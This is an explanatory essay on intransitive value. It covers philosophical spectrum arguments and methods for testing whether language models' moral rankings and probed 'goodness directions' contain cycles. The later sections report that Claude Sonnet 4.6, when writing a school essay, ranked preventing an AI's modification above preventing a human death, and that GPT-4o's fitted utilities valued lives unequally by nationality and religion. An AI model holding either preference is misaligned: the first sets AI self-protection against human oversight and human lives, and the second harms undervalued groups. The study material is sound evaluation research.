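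Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the Essentially Comparative View may be necessary for cycles but doesn't imply them. Voorhoeve shows how value could depend on the alternatives without producing cycles. Sparing billions a slight harm when nobody is dying is a different option from sparing them that harm when we could have saved someone's life instead. If we count these as two options with different values, the doctors' three choices no longer form a cycle. Temkin objects that transitivity then loses much of its use, because we can no longer fix the options first and compare them two at a time.

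Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, argues that cycles can arise without the Essentially Comparative View. Suppose each life in the table has a fixed intensity of pain and a fixed total amount of pain. If two lives have similar intensities, the one with less total pain is better. If their intensities are far apart, the one with the milder pain is better. These rules produce the cycle from A to Z, even though neither quantity depends on which life it is compared with. Muñoz uses similar rules for populations and concludes that transitivity is guaranteed only if value is both fixed and one-dimensional.

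Scoring each item separately along a goodness direction gives it a single number, so the resulting ranking is transitive and cannot contain a cycle. If "better than" does have cycles, the scores must get at least one comparison wrong.

### Which premise fails?

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, argue that the premises don't imply a cycle. They compare the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he must cover infinitely many shorter and shorter distances. Suppose torture has intensity 100, a hangnail has intensity 1, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The intensity falls to 90.1, then 81.2, and so on, but never reaches 1. Each pain could then be worse than the one before without any hangnail being worse than torture.

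Carlson replies in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that this works only if the steps can keep shrinking. If each step lowers the intensity by 1, 99 steps are enough. People probably can't distinguish infinitely many intensities of pain, and the argument needs only one convincing finite series. Pummer's premises avoid the problem by keeping the meaning of "slight" fixed.

The philosopher Michael Huemer rejects No Hangnails for Torture. He suggests that we often judge how bad something is by how much aversion we feel, and that this aversion doesn't grow in proportion when quantities are large. A billion years of pain doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a million years. So we would underestimate how bad Z is even if it were far worse than A.

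Huemer also argues that accepting the cycle leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone must endure either the pains in A, C, E and so on to Y, or those in B, D, F and so on to Z. We can turn the first collection into the second by replacing A with B, C with D, and so on to Y with Z. Each replacement is for the worse, so the second collection seems worse. But we can also turn the second into the first by replacing B with C, D with E, and so on, and then Z with A. If the cycle is real, each of these replacements is also for the worse, so the first collection seems worse too. A defender of cycles could deny that making every part worse makes the whole worse, but that would mean giving up another very plausible principle.

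Voorhoeve concludes that at least one of the judgements is suspect, but he doesn't single one out as the mistake. In psychological studies, people comparing two options that are similar in one respect tend to give too much weight to the other. When they compare neighbouring lives, they may therefore give too much weight to duration. When they compare A with Z, they focus mostly on the huge difference in intensity and may give duration too little weight.

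Pummer and Nebel argue that the judgements behind the spectrum argument cause trouble even without transitivity. Three years of torture are worse than two, but by No Hangnails for Torture, no length of time with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. So somewhere on the scale between them, enough time at one intensity must be worse than two years of torture, while no amount of time at the next, slightly lower intensity is. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* to intensity. By Tradeoffs, extra time can outweigh that slight difference when we compare the two pains with each other, so it would be strange if no amount of extra time could outweigh it when we compare each of them with torture. Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. A supporter of the Essentially Comparative View can answer that a comparison with torture brings in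 different considerations. Pummer replies that the demand for consistency is still appealing even if that view is plausible.

Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the table. Suppose this exactly makes up for the agony in A, so that A is neither good nor bad. (If three years isn't the right amount, we can change it.) The lives still seem to get worse from A to Z, and D is surely bad. Anything worse than something bad is also bad, so every life from E to Z is bad. But A is supposed to be worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts our assumption. Nebel thinks we should give up one of the judgements that produce the cycle, because the alternatives are to deny that anything is bad or to deny that whatever is worse than something bad is itself bad.

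Someone who takes "bad" to mean "worse than neutral" might object that this argument assumes transitivity, since it infers that Y is worse than neutral from the premises that Y is worse than X and X is worse than neutral. But Nebel also defends the corresponding principle about goodness on other grounds. If we want one thing and prefer a second thing to it, it seems impossible not to want the second.

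Handfield rejects Tradeoffs. He imagines someone who has clear preferences at most steps but can't choose between several years of bad flu and a longer period of migraine. A small payment doesn't settle the choice, so the person doesn't regard the two as equally bad. If the two are incommensurable, the longer pain isn't worse, which breaks the cycle.

One such gap isn't enough to avoid a contradiction. Suppose M and N are the only incommensurable neighbours in Nebel's original series. Then N is better than O, O is better than P, and so on to Z, which is better than A, which is better than B, and so on to M. By transitivity, N is better than M, so they are not incommensurable. With two gaps, the cycle splits into two separate chains and the contradiction disappears.

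Nebel objects that incommensurability doesn't help with another series, which begins with a bad life and ends with a good one. The first life combines a year of agony with a vast period of mild pleasure. At each step the agony becomes milder but longer and the pleasure more intense but shorter, until the last life combines three years of ecstasy with a vast period of mild pain. Suppose each life is either worse than the one before or incommensurable with it. Then the second life must be bad, because otherwise it would be better than the first. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the last life must be bad too, although it seems good.

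Nebel tentatively blames vagueness instead. In the *sorites paradox*, losing one hair never seems to make someone bald, but losing all of them does. Similarly, a slight drop in intensity never seems to matter much beside a great increase in duration, but many slight drops add up. In *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) argues that spectrum arguments differ in form from the sorites paradox, but that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis. For a similar series of populations, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that some members are merely "almost better" than the one before, a relation that isn't transitive. Kraut thinks that Temkin has answered the comparison with the sorites paradox, and that anyone who rejects a claim like Tradeoffs needs an independent reason to doubt it.

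### Spectrum cases in a test

None of these replies proves that betterness is transitive. Pummer and Nebel give good reason to think that at least one of the spectrum judgements is wrong, but there is no agreement on which. If the critics of transitivity are right, a model that tracked goodness perfectly could choose A over B, B over C and so on to Z, and then choose Z over A. It would fail the transitivity test because its judgements were accurate.

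Cases that affect who will exist can raise the same problem without huge numbers. Muñoz gives an example like this one, where the numbers measure well-being and a dash means that the person never exists:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

Suppose one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, counting only people who exist in both. World 1 can then be better than World 2 because it is better for Alan, World 2 better than World 3 because it is better for Betty, and World 3 better than World 1 because it is better for Chico. Many philosophers reject this principle, but a model that followed it would have intransitive rankings without choosing at random.

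By contrast, it is hard to think of a moral view that would justify a cycle among returning a wallet, leaving it where it is and keeping the money. Kraut points out that people rarely face spectrum cases in ordinary life, so a tester can leave these cases out and still learn how the model handles everyday comparisons.

A tester can look for a spectrum cycle by comparing A with B, C, D and so on until the model first chooses the other life over A. If this happens at L, and the model also chooses K over L, then A, K and L form a cycle, because the model chose A over K. Testing only A, B and C probably won't reveal a cycle, because those lives are so similar.

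The tester should report ordinary and spectrum triples separately, because a combined figure can hide an important difference. Suppose a test contains 900 ordinary triples and 100 spectrum triples, and two models each produce 45 cycles, an overall failure rate of 4.5%. If all of the first model's cycles are in spectrum triples, its judgments may simply match the intuitions of Temkin's audiences. If all of the second model's cycles are in ordinary triples, it fails 5% of the cases in which hardly anyone would defend a cycle, which is much stronger evidence of a fault.

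## Measuring cycles in a model's moral rankings

Pointwise scores can never form a cycle, so a goodness direction can't fail a transitivity test that uses only its scores. Neither can any other vector w, even one filled with random numbers. We would therefore learn nothing about the direction from finding no cycles in a million triples of scores.

### Where the check has content

Some tests look pairwise but are just as empty. A tester might run each scenario through the model separately, subtract one activation vector from the other, and call A better than B when w·(h(A) − h(B)) is positive. But this is just s(A) − s(B), and such differences always cancel around a loop:

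[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0

If each scenario gets its own score s, the differences s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Cycles become possible only when the model reads both scenarios together, because its assessment of A can then depend on B. Let g(A, B) be a number read from the activations for the whole pair, positive when A comes out better. The values g(A, B), g(B, C) and g(C, A) don't have to add up to zero. They could be 2, 1 and 0.5, which would rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

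A tester can also check whether the model's choices agree with the direction's scores. If the direction scores returning the wallet at 3.4 and leaving it at 0.6, but the model picks leaving it as better, the direction doesn't explain that choice. This check doesn't require moral labels either.

Such mismatches are common when language models grade text. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that lower-scoring answers can beat higher-scoring ones in head-to-head comparisons. Some mismatches are harmless, because scores can be too coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers that had tied on score although one was better by a reference standard. In direct comparisons, the grading model picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and matched the reference standard in 78.5%.

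Direct comparisons can also produce a winner when there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. It still picked winners when it had to choose, and often switched its pick when asked again. A tester should therefore give most weight to cases where the model's choice contradicts a large gap in scores.

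### What chance produces

The three pairwise choices among A, B and C can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so a model that chooses at random for every pair produces cycles in about a quarter of all triples. A cycle rate of 20% is therefore close to random.

Seven options form 21 pairs and 35 triples. If a coin flip decides each pair, an average of 8.75 triples are cycles. The 21 choices can come out in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways, and only 7! = 5,040 of these match a complete ranking, so the chance of getting one at random is about 0.24%.

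Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that counts cycles without checking every triple. If option i beats sᵢ of the other n − 1 options, the number of cyclic triples is

T = C(n, 3) − [C(s₁, 2) + C(s₂, 2) + … + C(sₙ, 2)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The formula works because every triple without a cycle contains exactly one option that beats both of the others, and C(sᵢ, 2) counts the triples in which that option is i. If seven options have 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins, the bracket is 15 + 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 34, so one of the 35 triples is cyclic.

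The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible value of T. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With seven options, the maximum is 14 cycles and coin flips produce 8.75 on average, so their average coefficient is 1 − 8.75/14 ≈ 0.38. A coefficient of 0.4 with seven options therefore shows almost no order.

A model can produce fewer cycles than chance without responding to the scenarios. Suppose it always picks whichever scenario comes first. Its choices form a perfect alphabetical ranking if the tester lists every pair alphabetically, but they produce cycles in about a quarter of triples if the tester shuffles each pair. Presenting each pair in both orders reveals the habit, because the model then picks a different scenario each time.

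Pokharel and colleagues note that a model could also avoid cycles by using a new random ranking on each run and applying it consistently. They therefore recommend checking whether repeated runs give similar rankings as well as counting cycles. They asked three small open models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most repeatable rankings on all four.

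### When choices are probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, so it may choose A over B only 60% of the time. To test transitivity, we have to decide which patterns of probabilities count as following a ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use three statistical models of choice:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking such that, for every pair, the language model chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
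- The *high certainty model* raises this threshold to 90%.
- The *general random utility model* allows many rankings. Each choice comes from a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture, and every ranking in the mixture is transitive.

The third model limits how the probabilities can fit together. Suppose A beats B in 80% of the draws and B beats C in 80%. Both must then happen in at least 60% of the draws, and in each of those the ranking also puts A above C. So A must beat C at least 60% of the time. In general,

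P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

These examples show how the three models come apart:

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No | No | No |

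A language model that chooses each option half the time in every pairwise comparison satisfies both the weak utility and random utility models, so satisfying them doesn't show that a language model has any moral preferences. In the fourth row, the more frequent choices form a cycle, but a mixture of transitive rankings can produce it, just as the majority preferences of three voters with transitive rankings can form a cycle.

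### Seven moral violations, five language models

Wasson and colleagues compared seven kinds of wrongdoing based on Moral Foundations Theory: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They used one-sentence vignettes that people had already rated for wrongness and sorted them into six blocks by severity. In the fourth block, for example, the physical harm is a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, and the loyalty violation is a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

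Each block contains one vignette of each kind, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers asked five language models which situation in each pair was morally worse, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in total. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model's first token, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

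The first three results columns show how many of the 12 sets satisfied each statistical model. The last column gives the number of cycles that Wasson and colleagues list for the individual sets.

| Language model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility | Cyclic triples, of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
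| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

The choices are far from random. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking in about one set in 400, but these language models did so in 36 of 60. Only 1.9% of triples were cyclic, against 25% expected by chance. Of the 24 sets that failed the weak utility model, 15 had just one cyclic triple out of 35.

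The high-certainty results show that most of these rankings were weakly held. DeepSeek V3.2 followed a ranking in nine sets, but in none of them did it have 90% certainty on every pair. Low certainty isn't necessarily a fault, since two violations in the same block may be about equally wrong.

Wasson and colleagues take the random utility results as evidence that the language models weren't sampling from several moral rankings. However, this test is very strict when choices are nearly certain. To pass, a model that always picks A over B and B over C must also pick A over C every time, not just 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 met the high certainty standard in some sets that failed the random utility test. A failure of that kind is much weaker evidence of incoherence than a cycle.

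The most damaging results came from reversing the order of presentation, which changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and block. Some of these changes were trivial. In the first block, GPT-5.2 swapped two neighbouring violations near the bottom of its ranking. But Grok 4.1 Fast almost reversed its ranking of the fourth block, and neither version contained a cycle. In one order it ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven violations, while in the other it ranked this below the bake sale and put a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body last.

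All five language models ran with reasoning switched off, so they produced the probabilities without any prior deliberation. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable.

### Noise or several rankings?

The simplest explanation for cycles is that a language model has one ranking and applies it with random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open models. One task used 50 characters from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people or groups.

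If each option has a fixed value and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the choice probabilities satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80%, and A over C only 70% breaks this rule without producing a cycle.

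Chawla and colleagues found more violations than such errors would produce, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model combines several rankings, each internally consistent. In most of their tests, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, with some of the largest gains on the Moral Machine. This doesn't directly contradict Wasson and colleagues, because a mixture can improve predictions without reproducing every probability exactly, as the random utility test requires. Chawla and colleagues also allow for random errors within each ranking.

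Some of these apparent moral outlooks may be confusion, since mixtures of rankings also appeared in questions of fact. When comparing the populations of American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed confused about Denver, combining rankings that placed it 3rd with one that placed it 41st.

### What averaging can hide

Researchers often average a language model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of violations, four of the five language models satisfied both the weak utility and random utility models. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged probabilities satisfied the random utility model, although none of its 12 individual sets of probabilities did.

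For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking exactly matches its ranking from the fourth block.

This invented example shows how an average can create a ranking out of two cycles:

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
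| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Ranking: A, B, C |

Both sets fail the weak utility and random utility models, but their average satisfies both models. Two sets that satisfy weak utility can also have an average that doesn't, because averaging two rankings can produce a cycle. This can't happen with random utility, since the average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Averaging can therefore hide a language model's failure on the random utility test but can't cause one.

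Whether averaging is legitimate depends on what varies between the sets. If the sets are noisy answers to the same question, their average may be closer to the model's real ranking than any single set. But the blocks in this study contain different acts. An average over running down a squirrel, throwing a cat across a room and hitting a pupil with a ruler describes the category "physical harm", which the model may not treat as a unit.

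### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest.

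They then assigned each outcome x a utility that varies at random around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the gap in utilities into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two means are equal, the probability is one half. Utilities fitted in this way predicted unseen choices more accurately for larger language models.

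Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the activations for each outcome alone. In larger language models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. This comes close to finding a direction that scores outcomes and agrees with pairwise choices, although the choices were about what the model would prefer rather than what is morally better. The fitted means also give each outcome a single score, so they are transitive by construction. The evidence for consistency therefore comes from the raw cycle rate and from how well the utilities predict choices.

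The contrast with Wasson and colleagues has several likely causes, besides the different language models and questions.

A cycle rate is the share of triples that are cyclic, whereas a set of seven violations fails if even one of its 35 triples is cyclic. If 1% of triples were cyclic, each independently of the others, the chance that a set had no cycles would be 0.99³⁵, or about 70%, so roughly three sets in ten would fail. Independence is only an approximation, but the calculation shows that "under 1%" and "24 of 60 sets failed" are closer than they sound. As shares of triples, the two results are under 1% and 1.9%.

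**Presentation order.** Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a language model that always picks option A is recorded as split 50–50. They argue that such a model is expressing indifference in the only way a forced choice allows, and combining the orders did make the fitted utilities better at predicting choices. This is plausible when the options are close in value, but it is harder to believe that Grok 4.1 Fast was indifferent between running over a squirrel and sponsoring a bake sale.

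Almost any language model can easily rank a kayak against an asteroid impact, but violations of similar severity are hard to rank. Pokharel and colleagues proved that if options are evenly spaced and errors become rarer as the gap between options grows, nearly all cycles involve close neighbours, so the cycle rate falls towards zero as options are added. In their housing and emergency data, however, the rate stayed roughly constant. Mazeika and colleagues used a varied list, which makes ranking easier, but they also favoured pairs with similar utilities, which may have offset some of that advantage.

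Cycles among items with similar scores may not matter much. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most measured inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking. A model that ranks two similar insults inconsistently may still reliably rank murders as worse than insults. A tester can check this by reporting cycles separately for pairs with small and large score differences.

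### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to measure how language models trade one good for another. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of quantities at which two curves have the same height. Suppose the curves for Japanese and American lives both have a = 1, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3.

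GPT-4o's estimated exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Arctotherium's *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* gives the full order by country, from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. This list has no cycle, and the ranking would be transitive whatever values we assigned to the lives of people from each country. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that a language model values people equally.

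The ten-to-one rate is indirect evidence, because researchers inferred it from fitted curves and GPT-4o never agreed to exchange ten people for one. If two curves have different slopes, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake. The prompt also presented the options as observations about the world. A language model might infer something about conditions in a country from news that lives were saved there, and prefer that outcome for reasons other than the value of the lives. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny favouring any nationality when asked directly.

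Exchange rates allow a stricter consistency check than counting cycles. If one unit of A is worth ten of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A should be worth 30 of C, provided that the rates don't depend on the quantities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a related test, using flights, apartments and hotels, for whether a single utility function measured in dollars can reproduce a language model's answers to different kinds of question. A language model could pass with the wrong utilities, for example by valuing one Japanese life at ten American lives in every question.

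### The same choice in a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, challenge the assumption that a language model has one set of exchange rates. They had five language models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or in answer to the bare question with no task. They presented each pair ten times in each order under each of these five conditions, which produced 122,500 choices per language model.

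The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Rankings within the human-lives category were among the least stable.

Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. Across the five contexts, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times the smallest for money against human lives. These ratios differ from the rates that Mazeika and colleagues read off their curves, so we can't simply multiply the ten-to-one figure by 2.47.

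Some of this variation must be noise, because the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. But a separate experiment on preferences between countries suggests that context matters more than wording or randomness. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness setting.

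The shifts can affect choices about life and death. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts. The value of a life presumably shouldn't depend on whether someone is writing an essay, though the model may partly have been predicting what such an essay would say.

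A transitivity test within a single context can't detect whether a language model's ranking changes between contexts, because the model could follow one transitive ranking in essays and a different one in video scripts. Mixing contexts in the test can produce a cycle that neither ranking contains. Suppose the essay ranking, from best to worst, is A, B, C and the script ranking is C, A, B. A tester who compares A with B and B with C in essays, but A with C in scripts, will find that the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

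## Running the checks on a direction, and what else passes them

Most published tests of moral consistency examine a model's answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, for example, used ten sets of three stories that varied only a person's demographic group. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets without extended reasoning and in one with it. These results don't show whether any particular direction in the model's activations is consistent, because the model might reach a stable verdict without using the direction, or have a stable direction that its answers don't follow.

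No published study appears to have run all three checks on a probed moral direction. Several have run parts of such a test, often on directions for truth or honesty.

### How to test a direction

The tester starts with a direction w, found by any method, and a model whose activations are open to inspection.

1. Write equivalent pairs, in which two texts state the same facts, and swapped pairs, in which two people exchange places. Have people who haven't seen the scores check every pair.
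2. Set some of the pairs aside. Use the others to choose the layer, the fitting method and the size of gap to tolerate, and then run the test once on the pairs set aside.
3. Compare the score gaps within pairs with the gaps between unrelated scenarios.
4. Repeat the comparison for random directions and for rival directions, such as one fitted to pleasant tone.
5. For transitivity, use the model's pairwise choices or a score read from both scenarios together, since separate scores can't form a cycle.

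A simple measure for the third step is the ratio

R(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x′)]² over matched pairs ÷ average of [s(x) − s(z)]² over unrelated scenarios x and z

In the wallet example, C and D are the matched pair, and A, B and C stand in for unrelated scenarios. Along w, C and D differ by 0.2, while A, B and C differ from one another by 2.8, 2.6 and 5.4, so R is 0.04/14.6, or about 0.003. For the social approval direction, u = (1, 0, 0), R is about 0.08. For the direction (0, 0, 1), R is 6, so exchanging Ana and Ben changes the score more than changing what the finder does.

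A low ratio means little on its own. Two versions of one story share a topic and most of their words, so their activations may be close together along almost any direction. The tester therefore needs to compare the ratio for w with the ratios for random directions.

Reserving pairs matters because a direction can fit the wording of the examples used to find it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an honesty direction in five model architectures. On questions in their original wording, the direction separated honest from dishonest cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. (AUC is the chance that a random honest case scores above a random dishonest one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On reworded questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating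 a question into another language and back all had similar effects.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, come closest to running a rewording check on a moral direction. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for 48 bad actions from those for 48 good ones, and found directions for good grammar and high price in a similar way. They then wrote 17 test sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. People's moral ratings were almost unrelated to their grammar ratings (a correlation of 0.05).

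In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, scores along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. The moral scores depended on the action described, and grammatical errors had no significant effect on them. But the grammar scores depended on both the errors and the action. The model's written grammar ratings were also affected by the action. It rated "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors.

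This is encouraging for the moral direction, but finding no significant effect across 68 sentences doesn't show that the gaps within pairs were small. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya also didn't swap people or look for cycles.

### How many directions pass

If a matched pair should get equal scores, then

w·(h(x) − h(x′)) = 0

so w must be perpendicular to the difference between the two activation vectors. For C and D the difference is (−1, 1, −2), and w misses by 0.2. The direction (1, 1, 0) passes exactly, because it gives both scenarios −3. So does every other direction in the plane perpendicular to that difference.

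Each additional pair removes one dimension, as long as its difference vector isn't a combination of the earlier ones. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation vector, 300 independent pairs leave

4,096 − 300 = 3,796

dimensions of directions that pass exactly. That leaves room for nearly anything. Suppose someone wants a direction that passes all 300 pairs and also scores 1,000 other scenarios by the number of letters in the text. This requires 1,300 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution whenever the 1,300 vectors involved are independent. The resulting direction would have a perfect record on the 300 pairs and nothing to do with morality. New pairs would probably expose it, since nothing forces it to give equal scores to texts it wasn't fitted to.

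The remaining space can be larger than you would expect from the number of pairs. If all 300 pairs exchange "Ana" and "Ben" in the same kind of sentence, their difference vectors may all lie close to a subspace of only a few dimensions. Adding different kinds of pairs therefore shrinks the remaining space more than adding more of the same kind.

Adding enough pairs eventually rules out every useful direction. In the wallet example, with three numbers per vector, one pair leaves a plane of passing directions, a second leaves a line, and a third leaves only the zero vector, which gives every scenario a score of zero. In the larger model, 4,096 independent pairs exclude every nonzero direction. They would exclude even a real goodness direction, because activations also respond to word order, length and names, and these effects are unlikely to cancel exactly along any direction. A tester therefore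 has to tolerate small gaps, and could require R to be below 0.05 and lower than for 99% of random directions. Any such threshold is a judgement call, so the tester should set it before seeing the results on the reserved pairs.

### What else passes

Even with unlimited pairs and a sensible tolerance, w is never the only direction that passes. If w·(h(x) − h(x′)) is zero, then −w·(h(x) − h(x′)) is too, so the reversed direction passes whenever w does.

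Any function of a passing score also passes, because if s(x) = s(x′), then f(s(x)) = f(s(x′)). For example, f could be the distance from zero. Returning the wallet then gets 3.4, keeping the money 2.0 and leaving the wallet 0.6. This might measure how morally serious an act is, and it would put heroism and atrocity together at the top. (With a tolerance, f also has to be smooth, because a function with a sudden jump can turn a tiny gap into a large one.)

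A score that is the same for every scenario passes too. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about written answers, that a model giving the same generic response to every story would seem perfectly consistent while showing no moral sensitivity. The ratio R guards against this because a constant score also has no gaps between unrelated scenarios, which makes R undefined.

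Sums of directions are harder to guard against. If w and u both pass exactly, so does w + u. A direction that is half goodness and half legality therefore passes, and it would agree with a pure goodness direction on most everyday cases.

Sign reversals and constant scores are easy to spot. It is harder to rule out rivals that respond to something real in the scenario.

| Rival | Rewording | Exchanging the people | A case that separates it from goodness |
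|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | Fails if the new wording changes the tone | Passes | One theft, told cheerfully and then grimly |
| Legality | Passes | Passes if the law singles nobody out | Hiding an escaped slave where the law forbids it |
| Social approval | Passes if approval doesn't depend on wording | Passes if approval doesn't depend on who acts | Hiding an escaped slave where most people condemn it |
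| Number of people harmed | Passes | Passes | Injuring one person by accident, and one on purpose |

Only the tone case can be used without first making a moral judgment. Its two tellings of the theft state the same facts, so a goodness direction must score them equally, whatever score the theft deserves. For the other three rows, someone first has to decide that hiding the slave is right or that intention matters.

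A direction that passes the checks could plausibly be tracking emotional tone instead of goodness. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions to everyday scenarios and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the conduct was on a 7-point scale. Positive emotions raised the ratings by up to 1.21 points and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15, enough to reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. Smaller models shifted more. A set of paraphrases that all keep the same tone would not reveal this problem.

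To check whether a direction tracks approval rather than goodness, a tester can change only the model's persona, which should not change a goodness score. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth and morality probes to eight models that had adopted a liberal or a conservative persona, and compared the probabilities the probes assigned to the same statements. Where the two personas differed significantly, the shift was in the expected direction with one exception, in a truth probe. The researchers chose the layer where the probes did best on ordinary statements, without using the controversial ones, to avoid picking a layer that suited their hypothesis.

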